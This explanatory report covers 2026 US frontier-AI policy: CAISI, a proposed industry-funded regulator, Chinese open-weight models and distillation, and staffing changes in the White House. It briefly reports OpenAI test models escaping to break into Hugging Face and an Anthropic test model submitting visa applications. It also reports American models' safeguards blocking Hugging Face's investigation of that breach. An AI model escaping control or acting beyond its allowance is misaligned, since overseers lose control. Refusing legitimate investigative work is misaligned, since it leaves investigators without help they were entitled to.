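"Sidelined" fairly describes CAISI's place in policymaking, but not its testing. In June it stopped being the obvious lead for reviewing frontier models' hacking skills and, at least for a time, lost its freedom to publish. Fall was still director then, so his resignation cannot have caused these losses. A director with more standing might have won the centre a named role in the order, but Fall had been in the job less than six weeks when Trump signed it.

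### Hassabis's proposal for an industry-funded regulator

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, told Axios that the treatment of Anthropic had been "a bit of a wake-up call". On 14 July he proposed a more systematic approach in an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The firms pay for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

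Hassabis wanted a similar body to set benchmarks that define a frontier model and test those models for signs of deception and for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology. AI companies would provide most of the money so that the body could pay for top researchers and large amounts of computing power. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if the dangers became serious enough. Hassabis hoped to have it running by the end of 2026.

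The idea quickly gained support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Even Sacks thought it better than direct government regulation. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, with the SEC as supervisor, and that Wiles was reviewing it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models.

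Critics doubted that a regulator would be tough on the companies that paid for it. Kahn described complaints that FINRA is too lenient. One consultancy found that FINRA labelled no risky brokerages "restricted" in the first year it had the power to do so, although the consultancy thought at least 13 deserved the label. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs an AI safety nonprofit, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise timetable for making them mandatory. Hassabis's condition that the tests first prove "effective and robust" does not specify who would decide whether they had.

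Former officials of the NSA and NIST, the two agencies competing over AI testing, raised further problems. Vinh Nguyen, who had been the NSA's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi, who had been NIST's chief AI adviser, wrote *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* with Duffy. They compared the funding model to that of the credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis after taking fees from the companies whose products they rated. They also warned that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies, and that the science of testing was too immature to certify a model as safe. They proposed keeping industry money away from the people who define "safe" and guaranteeing testers access to models for several years at a time.

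Another objection is that an American body would have little power over foreign developers. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questioned why rivals such as China would heed it. Mandatory tests could keep a foreign company from selling an untested model to American businesses but, as Kahn pointed out, they would do little about a model that a foreign government built for its own military.

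Hassabis did not mention CAISI. Thomas, who had proposed a self-regulator for AI in April, argued in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) that CAISI should form the core of the federal supervisor. The SEC knows how to oversee self-regulators, but it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help build a biological weapon. Thomas would move CAISI's testing of unreleased models from NIST to a new supervisory agency in the Commerce Department and leave its standards work at NIST.

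He also saw an advantage in a private board that the president could not dismiss. Under his plan, board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, only the board could remove them, and independent members would outnumber industry ones. The White House could still change the supervisor's leadership at will, but it could not remove the head of the testing body in four days, as it reportedly did with Burns. This protection would depend on Congress, since companies could ignore the body's rules until a law required them to join. Thomas suggested that, in the meantime, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary version and reward compliant companies with federal contracts.

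## The turnover and competition with China

Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, four days before the Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation. K3 performed nearly as well as the best American models, which revived an argument within the administration about restricting Chinese AI. Axios reported on both the argument and Fall's exit on 20 July.

### Kimi K3 and the demand for Chinese models

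K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and costs far less to use than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) lists its places in three independent rankings: third on Artificial Analysis's general index, second on Vals AI's index and first in a contest for front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Moonshot itself said that K3 still trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. K3 was also well behind the leading American models in the hacking tests that CAISI and its British counterpart published on 23 July, though NIST said that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

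Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights when Fall resigned. It had promised to do so by 27 July, and until then outsiders could use the model only through a hosted service.

Price explains much of the demand. Straight Arrow News reported that Chinese models cost as little as 18 cents per million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), while comparable American models cost roughly $4. That comparison probably exaggerates the usual saving, because it uses the cheapest Chinese price but a typical American one. CAISI found much smaller savings with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

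American companies were switching to Chinese models anyway. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models, Chinese models had made up more than 30% of weekly US use since February, up from an average of 11% the year before. Lindy, an AI startup, said in June that it had moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, a change its chief executive expected to save millions of dollars. In October the three most popular models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report. OpenRouter suits developers who compare different models, so its figures may well overstate the Chinese share of American business use. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent but says its AI work runs "overwhelmingly" on American models.

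Some users had other reasons. Uren describes how the American AI company Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI models that had escaped from a test in July. The leading American models' safeguards blocked the analysis because the models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, which kept its sensitive data in-house, and analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

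### The restrictions under consideration

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described four plans from 2025. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation had killed all of them, but K3 was reviving interest in a ban.

The Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI developers on its Entity List. American suppliers need a licence, which is hard to get, to sell controlled goods or technology to a listed company. The list mainly restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it, though Axios wrote that a listing would effectively cut off American access to the developers' models. Z.ai was already on the list under its former name, Zhipu. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, the American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf had integrated Z.ai's models anyway.

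A listing could still deter large companies. Under K3's licence, any business that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Few big cloud providers would want to sign one with a blacklisted company.

A second plan was a security advisory from the National Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director. It would not have been binding, but it would have given corporate security departments an official reason to refuse Chinese models. Agencies can also issue advisories much faster than regulations.

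The White House also considered an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models (run them on their own servers, often for customers) only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Nobody can honestly guarantee that a large model is secure, as the administration had found in June when it asked Anthropic for something similar. A cautious cloud provider would probably have treated the order as a ban, while a small company with little to lose might have taken the risk.

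The fourth plan would have affected users most directly. In the summer of 2025, Commerce circulated draft rules under its powers to protect domestic supply chains. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes two ways to use those powers. Commerce could prohibit one company's products, as it did with the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky in 2024, or a whole category of technology, as it did with Chinese technology in internet-connected cars in January 2025. Either method could stop American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to services in China.

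### Weights that companies have already downloaded

A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without contacting the developer, and neither Moonshot nor the US government can recall the files or switch them off. Straight Arrow News expected any new restrictions to apply only to unreleased models, which would leave companies such as Lindy largely unaffected. Commerce could in principle also forbid the use of existing copies, but inspectors would have to find them on private servers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* suggested that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

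Companies also modify the Chinese models they download. Cursor's maker built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and a ban would need to specify how much extra training a Chinese model needs before it counts as American.

Downloading gives only temporary protection, however, because models age quickly. A company that could use only weights from July 2026 would soon be at a disadvantage, so a rule on future releases would have little effect at first but more with each new generation. It would work best against large hosting companies, which are easy to identify and have the most to lose. Smaller users could still get new weights from copies posted abroad.

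China might cut off the supply of Chinese AI models before the United States does. In July, Chinese officials were reportedly considering export restrictions on the country's best models, including open-weight ones.

### National security officials and the "duopoly" argument

Officials who wanted limits feared that Chinese models might contain hidden backdoors and that American companies would come to depend on the models. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose author formerly led AI diplomacy at the State Department, gives some of the evidence for their side. In CAISI's tests, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist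 Party considers sensitive.

Sacks, by then an outside adviser, replied on X on 19 July that the leading closed laboratories, by which he meant OpenAI and Anthropic, were already a "duopoly" in revenue from AI models and wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. On the *All-In* podcast he argued that once Americans run a downloaded model on their own machines, it is "not a Chinese model anymore". *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that he cited Cursor and Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines, which had both built on Kimi K2.5. He said that if the government called such models stolen goods, it would cripple open-source development in the United States as well.

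Sacks was right that a model hosted on an American server need not send any data to China. But local hosting does not remove flaws or political bias that the model acquired in training, the problem CrowdStrike's result concerns. That is a good reason to test Chinese models but a weaker reason to ban them all. Even the former State Department official thought a rushed ban would fail and wanted the Commerce Department to publish tests and standards first. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* goes further and proposes that every model, American or Chinese, be required to pass safety tests before entering the market.

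Some evidence supports the claim about the laboratories' motives. A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies suggested a way to ban open-source models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, told reporters that he had not taken part in conversations with officials about banning Chinese open models, but this doesn't rule out that others at the company had. Restrictions would probably help OpenAI and Anthropic whatever their motives, because American open-weight alternatives were still weak. But cheap open models also help the kind of startups that Sacks's venture firm invests in. The commercial interests on each side are weak evidence of whether the security concerns are justified.

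### The distillation accusations

The administration narrowed its complaint in the week of Fall's resignation, when Kratsios and Bessent accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through large-scale distillation. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), officials distinguished this from the ordinary distillation that companies use to make smaller, cheaper models. In their view, the scale and the use of fraudulent accounts or other ways around the American companies' terms made it theft. This distinction let the administration attack Moonshot while supporting open-weight models. Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table".

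On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published the accusations in more detail in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and sent requests through resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around bans on users in China. The agencies also said Moonshot had used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3.

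The advisory describes distillation as the core of these companies' development, which is harder to accept than the claim that they used it at all. Because of the June export controls, Moonshot would have had less than three weeks of ordinary access to Fable 5 before releasing K3. That may be enough time to improve a model late in its training, but probably not enough to account for most of K3's ability. Dean Ball wrote that distillation could not explain away K3's performance, even though he by then worked for OpenAI, one of the companies complaining about distillation.

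The section on DeepSeek lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have had later versions of V3 in mind. The mistake does not refute the general accusation, but it is a reason for caution about the details.

The advisory imposed no restrictions, but it recommended that American developers look for suspicious accounts, share intelligence and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. By October Anthropic had put some defences in place. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the company stopped users from editing conversation history, an ability that had made it easier to extract the model's reasoning.

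### Later restrictions and the gap between the countries

The government tightened chip controls before it restricted any Chinese model. On 16 November, Commerce issued a rule to keep Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting computing power abroad. Overseas data centres serving companies in China and several other countries must now identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). The rule also added licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce saw a high risk of diversion.

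A week later Commerce put seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. Most belonged to Megaspeed, a Singapore business suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion in the rule but did not say that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. One of the seven was a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Alibaba had also been named in the September advisory, which concerned distillation rather than chips.

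Policy on the models themselves was milder. Reuters reported on 18 November that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making American companies disclose any use of Chinese models on their websites. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. It could have embarrassed the government, which had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations. The former State Department official had argued in the summer that such labels would mean little without public test results to explain them.

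The chip measures could matter more in the long run. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

Government testers last published broad estimates of the gap in the summer, before these measures. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking, it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Uren reports that the British institute put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, depending on the measure. In the spring, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. The estimates use different tests, so they do not prove that China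 was catching up, but even the lowest is twice the two months that DeepSeek had claimed for V4 Pro.

### What the departures changed

Most coverage linked Fall's exit to China only by timing. MeriTalk wrote that he was leaving as the administration weighed sanctions over distillation, and Straight Arrow News wrote that he resigned during a debate about Chinese models. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, mentioned the weekend's uproar over K3. None of them claimed that the dispute caused Fall to leave or that his absence would affect its outcome.

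Axios reported that pressure for a ban was growing partly because opponents such as Krishnan had left and national security hawks had grown louder. This is plausible, since Krishnan had worked in the White House when officials stopped the 2025 plans. But Axios also attributed the pressure to more powerful Chinese models and new fears about cybersecurity. K3 appeared just over two weeks after Krishnan left, so the effects of the two events are hard to separate.

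The Entity List is a better test because its history covers the months before and after the departures. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that an interagency committee approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies in 2025. The administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. As of June 2026, Commerce had not updated the list since October 2025, the longest pause in over a decade, according to MEXC's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026). The pause began about five months before Sacks left and continued afterward.

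Fall's exit is an even less likely cause of delay. CAISI can give the committee evidence, but officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decide whom to list. His exit did not hold up the centre's K3 results either. Results took much longer to come out in 2025, when the centre tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of the model's release but the findings stayed inside the government for months. The former State Department official blamed that delay on indecision among Commerce's leaders.

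The old plans do not appear to have moved forward after Krishnan left, which suggests that he was not the main obstacle to a ban. The framework that the White House completed in August explicitly left released open models alone. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Sacks, who had stopped being czar months earlier, held a similar position. By 18 November, officials had still not punished any Chinese AI developer over distillation, although Uren had thought in July that Entity List action against Chinese technology companies seemed certain.

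The departures most plausibly affected the September advisory, because opponents of regulation had blocked an advisory on Chinese AI in 2025. But the 2025 advisory would have discouraged American companies from using Chinese models, while the September one mainly gave American developers guidance on protecting their own. The campaign against distillation had also begun before Krishnan left. In April, Kratsios was already accusing China of stealing from American laboratories on an "industrial scale". Krishnan's exit may have made it easier for the agencies to publish the September advisory, but no reporting shows that he would have stopped them.

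## Who filled the vacant posts, and the exit of the national cyber director

Trump left the AI czar's job empty for just over six months after Sacks gave it up, then appointed Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, on 4 October 2026. Seven weeks later Clayton also took temporary charge of the national cyber director's office, because the director, Sean Cairncross, had left on 19 November.

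### How Trump came to name a new czar

Trump did not have to replace Sacks, since the job exists only when a president wants it. He returned to the idea in September, when several AI company leaders were calling for AI development to slow down. Trump called fears that AI threatened humanity a hoax. He also said he would create an "AI Force" and name a czar, but gave few details, according to Lotz and Curi (2026), in *Trump expected to tap DNI Jay Clayton as new AI czar*.

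By the end of the month, little seemed to have come of it. On the morning of 29 September, Gold (2026) wrote in *Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting* that neither the czar nor the task force was clearly a White House priority. Trump had lunch with AI executives that day. When Axios asked him that week whom he wanted as czar, he said he had "somebody in mind". Asked about Clayton, he said, "He's right here. That's a good idea." He announced Clayton's appointment on social media that Sunday. Lotz and Curi reported that he had already been warming to Clayton, so the choice was probably less casual than it sounds.

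Clayton is a lawyer, not a technologist. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and later became the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan. The Senate confirmed him as intelligence director on a party-line vote, and he took office in August. At the SEC he had supervised FINRA, the brokerage regulator on which Hassabis modelled his July proposal.

Clayton's public statements put him somewhere between the AI companies' critics and Trump. At his confirmation hearing he called AI "not only an opportunity but a threat". On CNBC in September he described it as a national security issue but rejected a pause in development because other countries would continue, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

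Clayton was a full-time official, so the 130-day limit that had applied to Sacks did not apply to him. But he took on AI in addition to a job that already involved coordinating 18 intelligence agencies, whereas Sacks's government work had been mostly about AI and crypto.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump put Clayton at the head of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and named three other leaders:

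- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law;
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which sets the rules for federal hiring;
- Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering.

Neither Lutnick nor Bessent, the two cabinet secretaries who did most to shape AI policy in the summer, was among them. That may have been deliberate. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described the group's mandate as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", which outsiders might find easier than the rivals themselves would. But their absence also meant the task force would have to persuade Lutnick before using export controls, the strongest power the government had yet used against an AI company.

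The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that this gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI, which puts the deadline at 12 February 2027. Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) adds that the task force set up various committees at the meeting.

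Michael was to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, while Clayton and Cairncross were to run a working group on the voluntary accord that AI executives had signed at the end of September. The accord provides for internal and external reviews of the companies' work. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

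The task force also agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". If those advisers are the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, Sacks, its co-chair, will help write the report. The council is due to expire in January, before the 120 days are up.

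The group's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The group's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but Stan relayed a Bloomberg report that participants in the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

### Using existing law

Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the task force was focusing on using current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly.

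Current law gives agencies some leverage over AI developers. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers and has long treated broken public promises as a form of deception. It could in principle bring a case against a developer that publicly promised outside safety reviews and then skipped them, which would give the accord some indirect legal force. Much would depend on how specific the promises were and whether Ferguson wanted to bring the case. The Pentagon can write safety conditions into its contracts. The National Security Agency, whose director decides which models the June order covers, belongs to the intelligence community that Clayton leads.

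However, none of these laws was written for frontier models. An FTC case usually begins after the harm has occurred, and contract terms bind only companies that want the government's business. To stop a model quickly, an official may have to stretch an old law a long way, as Lutnick did in his June letter to Anthropic.

### Early assessments

Two weeks after the task force began, Gold wrote that Clayton had received "mostly positive marks" in Washington, and quoted praise of him as "hyper-competent and a problem-solver". The praise came from people familiar with his work, some of whom presumably had to keep working with him. It concerned his manner more than his results, since there were hardly any results yet.

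Most of the criticism was about the job. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out that Trump had not said what powers the group would have or outlined any specific oversight. The charter seems to have done little to change this. A task force can coordinate agencies that have legal powers, but coordinating them does not give it those powers.

On December 3, the group's leaders and AI executives agreed on deadlines for four central goals of the accord, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Deadlines make it easier to see who has failed to comply, which is useful even in a nonbinding agreement. But they give little indication of whether the auditors will be independent or what will happen if they find a serious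 problem.

### Cairncross's part in AI policy

Before becoming national cyber director, Cairncross had been chief operating officer of the Republican National Committee and had run a federal foreign aid agency in Trump's first term. The Senate confirmed him as director in August 2025.

Cairncross became one of the more important officials on AI in the summer of 2026, largely because Mythos made hacking the government's most urgent worry about frontier models. His office worked on the June executive order, according to *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026). After the export controls took Anthropic's models offline, he held technical meetings with the company's leaders. He was also reportedly among the officials who told CAISI to pause its public reports.

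Cairncross's position probably weakened in October. Trump did not make him one of the task force's four leaders, and he had to share his working group with Clayton, its chairman. Thomas Lind, his former head of policy, joined OpenAI that month. Cairncross still had a formal role in AI policy when he left, but he was no longer an obvious candidate to lead it.

### Resigned, pushed out or fired

The news of his exit broke on Thursday 19 November, and the accounts disagreed from the first evening:

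| Account | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| He left amicably because he did not want to serve another two years | Two sources, speaking to Axios |
| Stephen Miller, the new White House chief of staff, pushed him out | Two White House officials, speaking to Axios |
| Trump "fully supported" firing him | One person close to the White House, speaking to Reuters |
| Trump backed his firing | A White House official and another person, speaking to Semafor |
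| He resigned of his own accord | A senior White House official and another person, speaking to Semafor |

All of these sources were anonymous, and some may have spoken to more than one outlet. Cairncross said only that it had been "the honor of a lifetime" to serve Trump.

*Trump's cyber chief is leaving before Democrats take over the Senate* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) gives the amicable version of Cairncross's exit, in which he left in November so that the Senate could confirm a successor before January. That motive makes sense, because Democrats had won control of both chambers on 3 November. But the White House first installed an acting director and decided only some days later to nominate her, which suggests it had not planned a quick confirmation. Cairncross had also given an on-stage interview at a Semafor conference on the Monday of his last week, which is odd for someone about to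 leave the job.

The other version has a clearer motive but a weak justification. One official told Axios that Cairncross "lacked the strong cyber credentials to perform the job", but that was equally true when Trump nominated him. The chief of staff had changed since then, and a White House official told Semafor that replacing Cairncross was one of Miller's first tasks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Kirsten Davies replaces Cairncross as US national cyber director*.

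The most likely explanation is that Miller wanted Cairncross gone and Cairncross agreed to leave, which would explain why one colleague called it a resignation and another called it a firing. Cairncross may well have been ready to leave anyway.

Several headlines connected the exit to a run of technology failures, which Hanson (2026) lists in *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos*. Microsoft's email and meeting services failed on 12 November. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration halted flights nationwide for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple and the National Security Agency reported problems early the following week.

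There is little evidence that the outages caused Cairncross's dismissal, although the timing is suggestive. Reuters' *Trump ousts cyber director after tech outages spark criticism* (2026) called the dismissal the administration's first major personnel move since the outages, but its source did not give them as the reason. The companies and agencies blamed separate causes, such as a software bug, an internal update and routine maintenance, and officials said there was no evidence of a coordinated cyberattack. Cairncross's office coordinated policy and did not run any of the networks that failed. The outages might still have made him easier to remove, or given Miller a convenient moment for a removal he already intended.

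### Who runs the cyber office

The first reports identified Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting director. On 20 November the White House announced that Trump had named her to lead the office (*President Trump Taps Pentagon Cyber Chief Kirsten Davies as National Cyber Director*, 2026). Davies had held senior security jobs at companies including Unilever, Estée Lauder and Barclays Africa, which addressed the complaint about Cairncross's credentials.

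The arrangement lasted about four days. On 23 November a White House official said Trump would nominate Davies for the permanent job because of the "overwhelming support" she had received. Starks (2026) explains in *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee* that a nominee for a post cannot also hold it in an acting capacity. The law makes an exception for some long-serving deputies, but Davies was not one. She therefore became a senior adviser in the office, and Clayton became acting director, to serve until the Senate confirms her.

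Clayton formally runs the office, but Davies probably does much of the daily work, since she has the expertise and he has two other jobs. *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) noted that Clayton had already been working closely with the office through his AI role. He had also become the administration's main spokesman on the outages, appearing on three Sunday television programmes the day before his appointment.

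Whether Trump fired Cairncross has a small bearing on Clayton's legal authority. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act lets the president temporarily fill a post with someone the Senate has confirmed for a different one if the previous holder dies, resigns or cannot do the job. The act does not mention firing, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it applies in that case. But a challenge to Clayton's authority seems unlikely because the office issues few decisions that anyone could take to court.

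Davies has little time to be confirmed, because the Senate normally returns unconfirmed nominations to the president when a Congress ends, and this one ends in early January. After that, Trump would have to nominate her again and find Democratic votes. She may get them, since the Senate confirmed her for the Pentagon job about a year ago and the objections to Cairncross's background don't apply to her.

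### The nomination for CISA

The administration had another cybersecurity vacancy to fill before January, that of CISA director. In the week after the midterm elections, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, security chief of the data-analysis company Palantir, for the post. CISA is one of the three bodies in charge of the June order's testing process. It had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director, according to *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

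At his hearing on 19 November, hours before the news about Cairncross, LoSapio refused to say who had won the 2020 presidential election and denied that rioters had attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Senators Thom Tillis, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, then said they would each place a hold on the nomination, according to Matishak. A hold would keep LoSapio out of any group of nominees that the Senate confirms together, but would not defeat his nomination. Starks expected the holds to delay his confirmation until 2027.

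Clayton had also avoided the question about 2020 at his hearing and still won confirmation. His qualifications were better regarded and, equally important, the Republican Senate had months left to vote.

By early December the posts stood as follows:

| Post | Last permanent holder | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI czar | David Sacks, until March | Jay Clayton, since 4 October |
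| Senior White House AI policy adviser | Sriram Krishnan, until June | No single successor |
| CAISI director | Chris Fall, until July | Arvind Raman, acting |
| National cyber director | Sean Cairncross, until November | Jay Clayton, acting; Kirsten Davies to be the nominee |
| CISA director | None in Trump's second term | Michael LoSapio nominated; senators' holds likely to delay a vote |

### One official instead of several

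On paper, Clayton's appointments reunited much of the authority over frontier models that had been split up over the summer. A company with a dangerous test result now has an obvious official to call. A dispute like the one between Bessent and Cairncross would also be harder to sustain, because Clayton is in charge of coordination and holds one of the two offices involved.

Clayton's authority has not grown as quickly as his list of titles. Lutnick still controls export licences, Bessent's department still houses Gold Eagle, and Miller now has the job Wiles held when she helped settle the dispute with Anthropic. If two cabinet secretaries disagree with Clayton, he can only take the matter to Trump, as Sacks would have had to do.

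Clayton's posts may also conflict. An intelligence agency that discovers a flaw in widely used software sometimes wants to keep it secret and use it for spying. The national cyber director's job is to improve the country's defences, which usually means getting the flaw fixed. The choice between the two will come up more often as AI models find more flaws. If different people held the posts, the president would at least hear both arguments. For now, Davies can make the case for defence, but only as Clayton's adviser.

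If Clayton left, the intelligence directorship and the AI czar's job would both become vacant, as would the cyber office if Davies was still waiting to take it over. The administration took six months to replace Sacks, who held only one relevant post. Clayton's main job, the intelligence directorship, has not been secure. Tulsi Gabbard resigned from it in May, and Bill Pulte, a housing official, filled in until August.

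The new arrangement probably allows quicker decisions than the summer's improvised one, but a resignation would probably disrupt it more. The cyber part should be temporary. If the Senate confirms Davies, Clayton will go back to two posts, though that is still a lot for one person.

### The bills to create a regulator

Members of Congress were instead proposing to write the government's role into law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) counted three major proposals, none of which had passed as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

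The proposals differ in how much they would require of companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

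Any of the three would remove some of the weaknesses that the turnover exposed. They would make it harder for a commerce secretary to change the testing body's mission, as would Obernolte's plan to make CAISI permanent. They would also prevent a company from ending the relationship because it disliked the new director, which his plan would not. Staff could point to a legal duty if told to stop.

Still, a law cannot make an agency's leaders stay, or make a president appoint them. Congress created CISA by statute in 2018, but its staff was still cut and its top post stayed vacant for a long time. The national cyber director's office is also statutory, and that did not protect Cairncross. A regulator inside the Commerce Department would still answer to the secretary, and the president could probably dismiss its head at will. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred the president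 from dismissing the single director of another regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, without cause.

The new powers could make the choice of director matter more. A bad CAISI director can waste a testing programme, but one with regulatory powers could block a competitor's model or approve a dangerous one.

If developers may release a model unless the regulator blocks it, a vacancy or staff shortage makes release more likely. Under Schiff's approach, a developer would have to wait for approval, so the same vacancy could hold up the whole industry. The delay would be harmful, but it would give AI companies a strong reason to press the White House to fill the job. They have not had such a reason with CAISI.

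None of this is likely to happen soon. Bills that have not passed by early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump has repeatedly said he favours a light touch, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start, so even if it became law in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028. Until then, federal oversight would still depend mainly on voluntary agreements and on whoever held the existing posts.
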